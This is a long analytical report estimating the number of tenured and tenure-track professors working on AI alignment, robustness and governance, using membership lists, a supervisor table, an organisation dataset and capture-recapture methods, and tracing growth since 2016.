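# Permanent Faculty Positions in AI Alignment and Safety since 2016

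## What is a permanent academic post, and who counts as an AI safety professor?

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies that build AI, charities, government institutes and universities all do this research. Within universities, students and researchers on short contracts do much of the daily work. A smaller number of professors hold posts with no end date, and they choose the projects, recruit the people and raise the money. No official body counts these professors. Any total depends at least as much on definitions as on how thorough the search is, so the definitions come first.

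### How a research group works

A professor runs a university research group much as an owner runs a small firm. PhD students join for several years and learn to do research by doing it. Postdocs have recently finished a PhD and take a temporary research job, often while they look for a lasting one. Some become professors. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 82 of 218 newly hired assistant professors had just come from a postdoc, more than from any other source. Postdocs also teach the people below them. Lewis Hammond, then a PhD student, warned applicants on a 2021 panel hosted by AI Safety Support that postdocs may do most of the supervising in a busy or famous professor's group.

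Grants pay for most of this. A grant is money that a government agency, charity or company awards for a stated project over a fixed period, and the professor has to apply for it. CRA's *Graduate Support* reports that in American computing departments in 2025, universities paid for 99 percent of teaching assistants, the doctoral students who earn a stipend by helping with courses. Universities paid for only 40 percent of research assistants (3,706 of 9,207), the doctoral students who earn theirs by working on a professor's projects, and outside money covered the rest. The sums per student are modest, with a median of about $27,400 for nine months, but a group with six students and two postdocs needs a steady run of successful applications.

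Raising that money is part of the professor's job. CRA (2025), in its survey instructions for departments, puts research at 40 to 60 percent of a professor's time, teaching at 20 to 40 percent, and service (committees, votes and unpaid work for the wider field) at 10 to 20 percent. So even a professor who researches only AI safety spends only about half of the working week on it.

### Tenure, the tenure track and soft money

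Tenure is an appointment without an end date, which a university can end only for narrow reasons. Most American universities take the wording of their tenure rules from a 1940 joint statement. *Tenure*, a short guide from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), lists the permitted reasons as "cause", which in practice means serious misconduct or failure to do the job, and extraordinary circumstances such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Tenure is meant to protect academic freedom by letting professors keep their jobs when their findings embarrass a company or a government.

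A tenure-track post is a probationary post that comes before tenure. The university appoints an assistant professor for a fixed period, usually five to seven years, then decides whether to grant tenure, and anyone it turns down has to leave. Academe Blog's *Academic Due Process for Non-Tenure-Track Full-Time Faculty Members* (2015) quotes the 1940 limit, a "normal maximum of seven years". Practice is looser, and CRA gives a range of five to nine years for computing.

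Permanent posts take different forms in other countries. Britain ended tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s. Its nearest equivalent is the permanent lectureship, an open-ended contract that follows a few years of probation and that a university can still end through redundancy. Canadian universities use the American ranks and a similar tenure review, and CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in both countries. In Germany a full professor is usually a civil servant for life, while a junior professor has a fixed term of about six years that leads to a permanent professorship only if the post came with a tenure-track promise.

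"Permanent post" here means a tenured or tenure-track post or its national equivalent. Some people on the tenure track will fail their review, but they are included because the university itself pays their salaries during probation and has a route for them to stay.

Soft money, by contrast, is salary paid from grants or gifts, and it ends when they end. NEA (2026), the yearly salary report of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, reports that about 286,000 full-time American faculty, 41 percent of the total, hold jobs that neither carry tenure nor lead to it. At public research universities, 61 percent of faculty are tenured or on the tenure track, only slightly more than the overall share. These figures cover every subject, and some jobs off the tenure track have long contracts, so they don't show what share of safety researchers have permanent posts. They are still a good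 reason not to assume that everyone on a department's staff page is permanent.

A title alone doesn't show whether a post is permanent. The University of California, for example, intends to fund its "Adjunct Professor" series mainly from sources other than the state's general funds, and people can hold these titles full time, part time or at zero percent time. An adjunct professor and a tenured one can look much the same on a web page.

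### A one-year post at Berkeley

In February 2026 a safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, advertised a one-year research scientist post. CRA describes research-only faculty as typically on renewable one-year terms, likely paid from external grants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science, had advertised another one-year job the previous autumn. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025) allowed for an extension, depending on performance and funding.

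Someone can do excellent work in such a job and still lose it. The rules at Berkeley's sister campuses illustrate this, though details vary by campus and union contracts add further terms. UC San Diego's *Professional Research (Research Scientist) Series* (2020) requires independent research equal to a professor's and limits people to eight years at the assistant rank. A senior research scientist can get an appointment with no end date, but only when the campus reasonably expects long-term funding, and the campus must say in writing that the appointment carries no tenure. UC Santa Barbara's *General Information* requires an end date for every research appointment. Researchers are also easier to dismiss. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Layoff and Involuntary Reduction in Time of Non-Senate Academic Appointees*, a budget shortfall is good cause for laying off academics who are not members of the Academic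 Senate, the body through which professors help govern the university.

The AAUP describes a tenured professor's appointment as "not subject to annual renewal". A university-wide financial emergency might threaten it, but the end of one grant does not.

Permanence matters for a young field that relies on a few funders because a professor's salary does not depend on the next grant. American universities commonly pay it for nine months of the year, and many professors top it up from grants over the summer. The salaries of the research scientist, the postdocs and most of the research assistants do depend on grants. In a funding slump, when the total money available for AI safety research falls for several years, the permanent post is the part of the group most likely to survive, though how much one professor could do alone is a separate question.

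### Alignment, robustness and AI governance

AI safety, as the term applies here, has three branches.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. One example is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a system's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the system to give answers that the second model scores highly. Alignment researchers study how this goes wrong, for instance when people prefer an answer that sounds right but isn't. Rachel Freedman, then a PhD student at CHAI, told the AI Safety Support panel that this kind of work was among the most popular topics for students there.

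Robustness research aims to keep AI systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. For example, an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for the eye to notice and make an image classifier mistake a panda for another animal. Some researchers look for such changes, and others try to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can affect a given classifier's answer.

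AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and policies that control how AI is built and used. A legal scholar might ask who should pay when an AI agent causes a loss: the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it or the customer who gave the instruction. The answer affects how much care each of them takes to prevent such losses.

None of these borders is sharp. Stephen Casper, another student on the panel, argued that many universities have supervisors whose work bears on safety but who would not call themselves safety researchers, and that explicit safety papers often differ from neighbouring ones only in framing and emphasis. If he is right, a search for people who use the word "safety" will miss some of those who do the work. A search by topic would include too many people, because much ordinary machine learning research aims to make systems reliable.

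### Three decisions behind every count

Every total depends on which posts count as permanent, how much of a person's work must be on safety, and whether people on leave are included. Five invented examples show how much these choices affect the total.

These five example researchers differ in whether their posts are permanent and how much they work on AI safety. The first is a tenured computer scientist who works almost entirely on alignment. The second is a tenured robustness theorist who proves theorems about classifiers and never uses the word "safety". The third is a tenured law professor who has written one paper on liability for AI and thirty on contracts. The fourth is a tenured alignment researcher who works full time at an AI company while on leave from a university that is keeping the post open. The fifth is a research scientist on a one-year contract who works only on alignment.

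| Rule | Alignment professor | Robustness theorist | Law professor | Professor at a company | One-year scientist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contract, any safety work | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Permanent posts, any safety work | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Permanent posts, mainly safety | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
| The same, without people on leave | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
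| The same, only if they call it safety | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |

So the total for the same five people can be anything from one to five, depending on which rule in the table is used, and a sensible person might choose any of those rules.

CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, offers a model for defining a permanent post. According to its *FAQ*, a person must be full-time, on the tenure track and able to supervise computer science PhD students alone. This rule is clear and fairly easy to check, but it would exclude the hypothetical law professor and nearly everyone else in law or political science who studies AI governance. A count of safety professors therefore needs a similar rule that isn't restricted to one subject.

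Judging how much safety work is enough is harder, and real cases are less clear than the invented ones. The Pierson Lab (2026) at Berkeley is affiliated with CHAI and a programme in computational precision health. Its April 2026 advertisement invited applicants interested in the health sciences, the social sciences or safe and reliable machine learning, and the first project on offer used language models to speed up scientific discovery. The lab's head would be counted on the basis of affiliation but probably not on the basis of main subject, though one advertisement is weak evidence of what someone researches.

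Whether to count a professor who is on leave at a company depends on what the count is for. The professor still holds the post, may come back to it, and may well keep the university from hiring a successor in the meantime, but the university gets little or no safety research from that person this year. Existing rules differ. The 2018 instructions for IPEDS, the US government's survey of colleges, were to include staff on leave who remained on the payroll as well as their temporary replacements, so one post could be counted as two people. The CSRankings rule leans toward exclusion, since it defines full-time as at least a 75 percent appointment for the whole academic year. A professor who moved to a half-time appointment to work at a company would not qualify.

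Some of the trouble comes from using one number to measure both permanent posts and research effort. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for statistics on research, defines headcount, the number of people, separately from full-time equivalent (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one. In the invented case, the two permanent safety professors on campus supply between 0.8 and 1.2 FTE of research, using CRA's estimate that they spend 40 to 60 percent of their time on it. The one-year scientist, whom every rule about permanence excludes, supplies 0.6 to 0.8 alone, by CRA's figure for research faculty. A count of permanent posts measures how much of the field has a lasting position, but it is a poor guide to who does the research.

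A strict count and a broad count give the lowest and highest plausible numbers of AI safety professors. The strict count includes only people in permanent posts whose main research is AI safety. The broad count includes everyone in a permanent post who does some AI safety research or offers to supervise it. Both ignore hours worked, so a professor on leave is included as long as the university keeps the post. Both also include the robustness theorist, regardless of the wording on the theorist's web page. In the table, the strict count is three and the broad count is four. The gap should be far wider among real professors, because a single paper or a willingness to take a student is enough to qualify for the broad count.

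A narrower label helps when judging a person's whole output is impractical. The "core nineteen" are the 19 people named on both the faculty list of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, and the supervisor list of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Appearing on both lists is decent evidence that a person belongs to the field, though the evidence is weaker if one compiler had read the other's list. It does not prove that the person holds a permanent post, which still needs to be checked for each name.

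## How many are there now?

No official count of AI safety professors seems to exist. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys American and Canadian computing departments every year about their numbers of tenured and tenure-track faculty, other faculty and new hires, but it sorts faculty by type of post and has no category for AI safety. Until 2025, CRA did not formally define labels such as "Researcher", so each department interpreted them itself.

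Unofficial directories don't provide the missing count. Rice's *AI Watch* lists 9,061 positions held by people around the AI safety field, but 8,928 of them have no subject listed, and the directory was last updated in June 2024.

Three lists made for other purposes are good enough to base an estimate on: a membership page for academics, a table for PhD applicants and a dataset of research organisations. From these, this report estimates about 35 to 70 professors on a strict count and about 120 to 300 on a broad one, though several steps in the calculation are open to argument.

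### Two lists of people and one of organisations

The longest list of names is the faculty section of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which had 64 members in November 2026. Professors apply to join, and membership gives them a route to funding for PhD students and postdocs who work on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The institute also suggests that applicants for its PhD and postdoctoral fellowships use the page to find a mentor.

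The Future of Life Institute listed 34 faculty members on the same page in April 2024. All 34 were still listed in November 2026, along with 30 new ones. At least one of the 34 has probably left the field or their university in those two and a half years, so the list probably includes everyone who has ever joined.

80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists 58 people for students who are deciding where to apply. (Its counter shows 59 records, but one is a request for feedback.) Each entry gives a name, an institution and a research area, but no job title or date. Thirteen people are under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 17 under a catch-all heading. There is no heading for AI governance. 80,000 Hours includes people it thinks could supervise a safety PhD, which is a much lower bar than mainly working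 on safety.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, which includes alignment and robustness but not governance, and estimates how many FTEs each one had. In September 2025, 67 of them were active, with an estimated 604 FTEs in total. The total was first published as 620, but McAleese corrected the table after a reader noticed that one organisation was listed twice.

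Fifteen of the active organisations are university research groups, excluding a student team at Harvard. Together they have 126 FTEs, or 21 percent of the total. Thirteen are named after the professor who leads them, and the other two are CHAI at Berkeley and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The estimates range from 1 FTE for Roman Yampolskiy at Louisville to 20 for the Stanford centre. Most of these people must be students and postdocs, since the 13 groups named after one professor average more than seven FTEs each. The 126 FTEs therefore don't measure the number of professors, but the dataset does show which professors lead a group that an outsider searching for AI safety organisations would notice.

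### The argument over McAleese's method

A researcher at CHAI objected in the comments that McAleese had counted the people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. In the researcher's experience, many people in academia do safety research without the label, and some of them work on little else. The researcher acknowledged that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but expected the undercount to be larger than this overcount.

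The same commenter pointed out that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that openly brand themselves as AI safety. The commenter also estimated that CHAI had about 18 FTEs, while McAleese had given it 10.

McAleese agreed with the point about labels and described the total as a proxy for the size of the field. He said it would leave out a researcher who splits the week between ordinary language model work and new alignment methods, and that he might add an "other" category for such people. He had found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and had then visited their websites himself to estimate their size. He asked readers to send him any he had missed. He told another reader that the final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess" based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles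 and published work.

A search like that will find a group with its own website and "alignment" in its name, but it is much less likely to find a professor with four students and a page on the department's server. CHAI is only one example, which is too little evidence to scale every university group up by the same 80 percent, but it is fairly clear that the search produces an undercount.

McAleese's estimates for past years rose between his 2022 and 2025 posts, which suggested to another reader that he kept discovering people who had been in the field all along. If that pattern held, the reader argued, the current total was too low by 50 to 100 percent. But as McAleese replied, part of the rise came from a change in his model. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in 2025 he gave each one its present size for every year since its founding.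 That change alone raises the estimates for early years, so this part of the rise is not evidence that people are missing from the current total.

### The core nineteen

Nineteen people are on both the Future of Life Institute's list and the supervisor table.

| University | People on both lists |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Oxford | Alessandro Abate, Maike Osborne, Philip Torr |
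| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Max Tegmark |
| New York University | Samuel Bowman, He He |
| Toronto | Roger Grosse, Zhijing Jin |
| Cambridge | David Krueger |
| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer |
| Chicago | Victor Veitch |
| ETH Zurich | Florian Tramèr |
| Louisville | Roman Yampolskiy |
| Princeton | Jaime Fernández Fisac |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li |

Some names differ between the two lists. The supervisor table has Osborne under an earlier first name and spells Torr's first name differently, and Steinhardt's and Fisac's names also vary slightly. Matching only identical spellings would have found 15 people instead of 19, a difference that substantially affects the later calculations.

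The nineteen professors work at 12 universities, and 12 of the professors are in the United States. Eight of the nineteen also lead a group in McAleese's dataset. The Future of Life Institute lists 11 of the nineteen as assistant professors, two as associate professors and six as full professors. Some of these titles are probably out of date, but if they were all current, more than half of the best-documented people in the field would still be waiting for a tenure decision or its equivalent.

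The two lists have 64 and 58 names, and 19 are on both, so together they name 103 people.

### Job titles and old addresses

Some of the 103 don't hold permanent posts, going by the titles on the institute's page. Adrian Weller at Cambridge, Brad Knox at Texas and Clark Barrett at Stanford hold some form of research professorship, and CRA's definitions separate research roles from the tenure track. Fazl Barez is a senior researcher at Oxford whom the institute listed among its non-faculty researchers in 2024. Vincent Fortuin leads a research group at Helmholtz AI and the Technical University of Munich. Michele Neitz is a visiting professor at the University of San Francisco's law school, and Michael Hippke is a lecturer at an observatory in Germany. This screen may misclassify one or two of them, because titles mean different things in different countries.

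Removing these seven leaves 57 of the institute's 64. The 57 include three people, at Bristol, Tufts and Western University in Ontario, whose titles the page doesn't list.

The supervisor table is harder to screen because it doesn't list titles. The only obvious exclusion is Peter Clark, who is at the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. That leaves 57 names, 38 of which are not on the other list. Those 38 are counted mainly because nothing rules them out. After screening, the two lists name 95 people.

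Outdated affiliations are a smaller problem. All three sources list Krueger at Cambridge, while Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes him as a professor at the University of Montreal, but he counts once either way. An old affiliation distorts the total only when the person has left academia or given up the permanent post, which can be hard to judge from lists. Both lists still place Bowman at NYU, but McAleese marks his research group there as closed in 2024. He stays in both counts because their rules include people on leave as long as the university keeps the post.

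The lists can also undercount by missing new appointments. The Transformer article mentions Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher about to become a professor at Boston University, who is on neither list.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture estimation to count animals when they can't see them all. Suppose a biologist nets 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 40 fish, and 10 of them have marks. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, and the lake holds about 200. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both.

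The two lists can serve as the two catches. Of the 64 names on the institute's list, 19, or about 30 percent, are also among the 58 in the supervisor table. If the table also includes about 30 percent of everyone else, the total is 58 × 64 / 19, or about 195. The screened lists give 57 × 57 / 19, or 171.

Because the overlap is so small, the estimate of 171 is sensitive to chance. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 120 to 215. That interval assumes the method suits the problem perfectly, which it doesn't, for several reasons.

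The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. But both lists are meant for the same kind of student in the same English-speaking community, and whoever compiled one could easily have looked at the other. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Other differences push the estimate up. Professors have to apply to join the institute's list, and one benefit is funding for students. A professor with plenty of grants has less reason to apply, which may be why Chelsea Finn and Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Dan Klein at Berkeley are only in the supervisor table. Meanwhile, the institute's list includes professors at Teesside, Niagara and Federation University in Australia, which someone making a table for PhD applicants might well leave out. If each list mostly includes people who tend to be missing from the other, the overlap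 is too small and the estimate is too high. It isn't possible to say which effect is larger.

The population also has to stay the same between the two catches. The April 2024 copy of the institute's list allows a rough test of how much this matters.

| Copy of the institute's list | Names on it | Names in the supervisor table | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 34 | 58 | 17 | 116 |
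| November 2026 | 64 | 58 | 19 | 195 |
| November 2026, both lists screened | 57 | 57 | 19 | 171 |

Half of the institute's 2024 members are in the supervisor table, but only two of the 30 people who joined later, Jin and Torr, are. The field may have grown that fast, 80,000 Hours may have stopped adding newer professors to the table a few years ago, or the institute may have started to attract a different sort of academic. It is hard to tell which, because the supervisor table has no date. The estimate changes by 80 people depending on which copy of the institute's member list goes into the formula. The method supports little more precision than a range of 100 to 200, which covers only the people these lists could have included.

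The estimate also doesn't cover professors whom neither compiler was likely to come across.

### China and the rest of the world

By the addresses on the lists, the 95 people who pass the screen are in these places.

| Country or region | Future of Life Institute | Supervisor table | On either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 37 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Canada | 6 | 6 | 10 |
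| Rest of Europe | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Australia | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Israel | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 57 | 95 |

Eighty-four of the 95 are in four English-speaking countries. None of the 95 is at a university in China, India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore, and none is in Africa or Latin America. McAleese's 15 university groups are even more concentrated, with 13 in the United States, one at Cambridge and one at Peking University, led by Yaodong Yang.

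For China, at least, the zeros reflect how the lists were made. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety work in China, identified 11 key research groups that had written a large share of the country's papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced models. Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 such papers a month. Those figures are now old, and Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since announced a 2026 edition of the report. Peking University and Tsinghua University are founding members of a national AI safety association, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Not every research group is in a university, and a group may have several professors or none, so the number of posts can't be worked out directly from the 11 groups.

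Published papers give another way to estimate how many people the lists miss. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that, among the most cited tenth of AI safety articles in each year, 44 percent had authors at American institutions, 18 percent at Chinese ones and 17 percent at European ones. If professors were spread across countries in the same proportions, the roughly 104 of the 171 who are in the United States would imply about 40 in Europe and a little over 40 in China. The lists point to about 36 in Europe, including Britain, which is close to the estimate, but they have found none in China.

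This calculation is loose. Company researchers write some of the papers, and the observatory only looked at articles with English titles or abstracts and calls its numbers fuzzy estimates. Still, the calculation shows roughly how large the gap is, and counting China as zero would certainly be wrong.

### The strict count

The strict count needs more judgement, because none of the sources records whether safety is someone's main subject.

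The evidence is strongest for the 22 people who appear in at least two of the three sources. They are the core nineteen plus Scott Niekum at Massachusetts, David Bau at Northeastern and Dawn Song at Berkeley, each of whom is on one list and leads a group in McAleese's dataset. The estimate counts all 22 as mainly safety researchers, which is generous for a few whose work is broader.

Another 73 people are on one list only. Some clearly belong in the count, such as Yoshua Bengio at Montreal, who has turned much of his work toward the dangers of advanced AI. Others are listed because a student could do safety work in their group. For example, David Blei at Columbia is best known for statistical models of text, and Elad Hazan at Princeton for the mathematics of optimisation. Probably between a tenth and half of the 73 work mainly on safety.

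Some people are on neither list. McAleese assembled his dataset by a different route, so it can serve as a small test of how many the lists miss. It includes 13 professors who have a group named after them, and 11 of those are on at least one of the two lists. The exceptions are Shi Feng at George Washington University and Yaodong Yang. If the lists include 11 out of every 13 such professors, the total should be multiplied by 13/11.

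| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in at least two sources | 22 | 22 |
| People on one list who work mainly on safety (a tenth to a half of 73) | 7 | 37 |
| Subtotal | 29 | 59 |
| After allowing for people on neither list (× 13/11) | 34 | 70 |

Rounded, this gives a range of 35 to 70, with 50 a reasonable single estimate. The upper end is less certain than the lower because thirteen professors are a small sample, and if the lists include only 60 percent of safety professors, the upper end rises to nearly 100. All three sources also miss most professors of law or politics who specialise in AI governance, so if the range is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high.

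McAleese's dataset can be used to check this result. Its 13 groups named for a professor have 96 FTEs in total, or about 7.4 each. If 35 to 70 professors all ran groups of that size, universities would have 260 to 520 FTEs in technical AI safety, two to four times the 126 in the dataset. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because large groups are easier to notice and the average professor probably has a smaller one. The rest of the gap is consistent with the CHAI researcher's complaint that academics are missing from McAleese's total.

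### The broad count

The broad count includes faculty who do some safety research or offer to supervise it. The 95 names are close to a minimum for that count, though some of their titles are unconfirmed. The low end of the range, 120, is the lower bound of the 95 percent interval around the screened estimate of 171.

The high estimate starts from the top of the same interval, about 215. Adding Chinese professors in proportion to the papers raises it to roughly 270, and allowing for governance specialists and the other countries counted as zero raises it to about 300. The same two additions to the central estimate of 171 give about 240, which is a fair single figure.

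The figure of 300 is the least reliable of these numbers. A professor who has written one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules qualifies, but has no particular reason to join the institute's list or appear in a table of safety supervisors. Checking several years of conference papers author by author would probably turn up more than 300.

Either way, these professors are a very small part of their profession. The two lists include 68 people in the United States and Canada who pass the screen. In 2025 the Computing Research Association collected data on 7,478 computing faculty there, including teaching and research staff off the tenure track. The 68 would be less than 1% of that total even if they all worked in computing departments, which they don't.

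## How fast has the number grown since 2016?

The number of professors who work mainly on AI safety has probably grown from between 8 and 16 in 2016 to about 50 now, which is growth of 12 to 20 percent a year. Nobody counted them in 2016, so the starting figure comes from tracing back the careers of people in the field today.

### The field in 2016

AI safety was a very small field in 2016 and 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for work on the risks of superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. In 2017 Robert Wiblin, also writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe.

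Few of those people were professors. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), nearly all the work in 2014 took place at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, which together spent $1.75 million that year. By 2016 spending had risen to about $6.6 million and more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme, but MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows.

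Most of the money for technical safety work at universities came through one grants programme, run by the Future of Life Institute. *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced in 2015 that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million. Vincent Conitzer's team won a grant to build a system that makes moral judgements the way people do, weighing promises and intentions as well as consequences.

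These grants were too small to create permanent posts, though they could lead existing professors to spend part of the week on a new subject. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had contributed $1.186 million, reviewed the programme after a year and a half. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. It believed the programme had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do on safety, but it was unsure how large the effect was.

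### Nineteen careers

The core nineteen, who appear on both the faculty list and the supervisor list, are a small enough group to date each person's entry into the count individually. The table below counts people once they both hold a permanent post and work mainly on safety.

| Person | First permanent post | Mainly safety from | Joined the count | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2008 | 2011 | 2011 | there by 2016 |
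| Stuart Russell | 1986 | 2016 | 2016 | there by 2016 |
| Anca Dragan | 2015 | 2016 | 2016 | there by 2016 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2019 | before the post | 2019 | hired |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2020 | before the post | 2020 | hired |
| Sharon Li | 2020 | before the post | 2020 | hired |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2021 | before the post | 2021 | hired |
| David Krueger | 2021 | before the post | 2021 | hired |
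| He He | 2019 | 2021 | 2021 | changed subject |
| Samuel Bowman | 2016 | 2022 | 2022 | changed subject |
| Vincent Conitzer | 2006 | 2022 | 2022 | changed subject |
| Roger Grosse | 2016 | 2022 | 2022 | changed subject |
| Max Tegmark | 1999 | 2022 | 2022 | changed subject |
| Florian Tramèr | 2022 | before the post | 2022 | hired |
| Maike Osborne | 2012 | 2023 | 2023 | changed subject |
| Philip Torr | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | changed subject |
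| Victor Veitch | 2020 | 2023 | 2023 | changed subject |
| Alessandro Abate | 2009 | 2024 | 2024 | work renamed |
| Zhijing Jin | 2025 | before the post | 2025 | hired |

The appointment years are the commonly known ones and were not checked against each person's CV, so a few could be off by a year or two. The safety years are less certain. For Yampolskiy, He, Bowman, Conitzer and Tegmark, the table uses the founding year that McAleese's dataset gives for their research groups. Russell and Dragan get 2016 because CHAI opened at Berkeley that year. Abate gets 2024 because he was on the Future of Life Institute's list by April of that year. The dates for Grosse, Osborne, Torr and Veitch are rough judgements about when their work turned to safety. Osborne's turn certainly came after January 2015, when, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, he spoke about automation's effect on employment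 at a Future of Life Institute conference.

| End of year | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core nineteen in the count | 3 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

The number grew from 3 to 19 in ten years, or about 20 percent a year. Ten of the 19 already held permanent posts at the end of 2016, but only three of those ten worked mainly on safety at the time.

Eleven of the 16 additions came in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The four rough dates all fall in those years, so moving them by a couple of years would make the rise less sudden but would not change the totals for 2016 and 2026. A top ten of universities for AI safety that Yampolskiy published in 2020, based, he wrote, "solely on his biased opinion", offers a little outside support for the timing. It left out MIT and New York University, which together account for four of the 19, all added in 2021 or 2022.

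The near-stop in growth after 2023 is probably an artifact of the data. The nineteen include only professors who appear on both lists, and the supervisor table has hardly any of the institute's newer members.

### Hired, converted or renamed

The count can grow when a university hires a safety researcher, when an existing professor switches to safety, or when people start to call a professor's existing work safety research. Of the 16 people added after 2016, seven were hired, eight switched to safety, and one was already doing work that people later called safety research.

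Faculty hiring is slow. Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford when he received a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute for a summer programme, and he became a professor four years later. Someone who became interested in AI safety as a new student in 2015 could hardly have been a professor before 2020. The institute's own PhD fellows have since begun to become professors, as Jin held one of its fellowships before moving to Toronto.

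A professor who already has a permanent position can change subject within a year. Seven of the eight who changed did so in 2022 or 2023, around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Professors can also leave the subject again, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an early interest will last. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, described one faculty member there who wanted to design a course that would include ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and four others who were reading up on the subject. Neither list includes anyone from Amsterdam today.

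Renaming is the hardest of the three to measure. Abate works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system can't do certain things, and he did so long before anyone listed him as an AI safety professor. One commenter on the Amsterdam post pointed out that academics had for years used the word "safety" to describe work such as the University of York's research on safe autonomous systems, and that people worried about extinction had mostly ignored this work.

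Professors have a financial reason to relabel their work as AI safety, since joining the institute's list can bring funding for their students. After the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy was more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continued the work they would have done anyway.

The count of only one renamed person out of 16 depends on generous sorting. Li studied how a model can recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data, Fisac studied safe control of robots and Tramèr studied attacks on machine learning. Universities may have hired them as specialists in those subjects, and they or other people may have added the safety label later. Torr and He could also have kept more of their earlier work than "changed subject" suggests. Moving all five to the renamed group gives four hired, six changed and six renamed.

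| Route | Share of the 16 additions |
|---|---|
| Universities hired safety researchers | 25 to 44 percent |
| Professors changed subject | 38 to 50 percent |
| People renamed existing work | 6 to 38 percent |

Sixteen people are too few to generalize from these shares to the whole field, and the mix may be different among newer professors. About half of the people who joined the institute's list after April 2024 are assistant professors, most of whom probably got their posts in the last six years or so. Hiring may therefore have played a larger role for this group, although a university that hired an assistant professor of machine learning may have had no interest in safety.

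The strict count includes robustness work whatever its author calls it, so a robustness researcher who later adopts the safety label does not add to the total and should have been counted in 2016. Leaving such researchers out of the 2016 count overstates growth. If Abate's earlier work counts, the 2016 figure is four and the growth rate falls to 17 percent.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. It argued that some of their work on ordinary reliability must also help with the long-term problem. Even if each unit of that work was worth 80 percent less than work aimed directly at the problem, the total could be of the same order of magnitude as the explicit safety community's contribution. On that view, the field was never as small as 100 people, and much of its apparent growth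 since 2016 is a change in who gets noticed.

Commenters objected that the hard parts of alignment need focused attention and are unlikely to be solved by people trying to do something else. One put the explicit safety community's share of the useful work at 70 percent, which implies a much steeper discount than 80 percent. Neither side could measure usefulness, and the essay warned against trusting the model's averages. The disagreement mostly affects the broad count, because the strict count requires safety to be the main subject and so excludes nearly all of those tens of thousands, both in 2016 and now.

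### The people who left

The nineteen come from recent lists, so they can't include anyone who was a safety professor in 2016 and has since retired, moved to a company or lost interest. Leaving those people out makes the 2016 figure too low and makes growth since then look faster than it was.

Nick Bostrom is the most obvious person the two lists may have missed. He ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and was recommended for a $1.5 million grant in 2015. His Oxford post may not have been permanent in the sense used here, because the institute depended heavily on grants.

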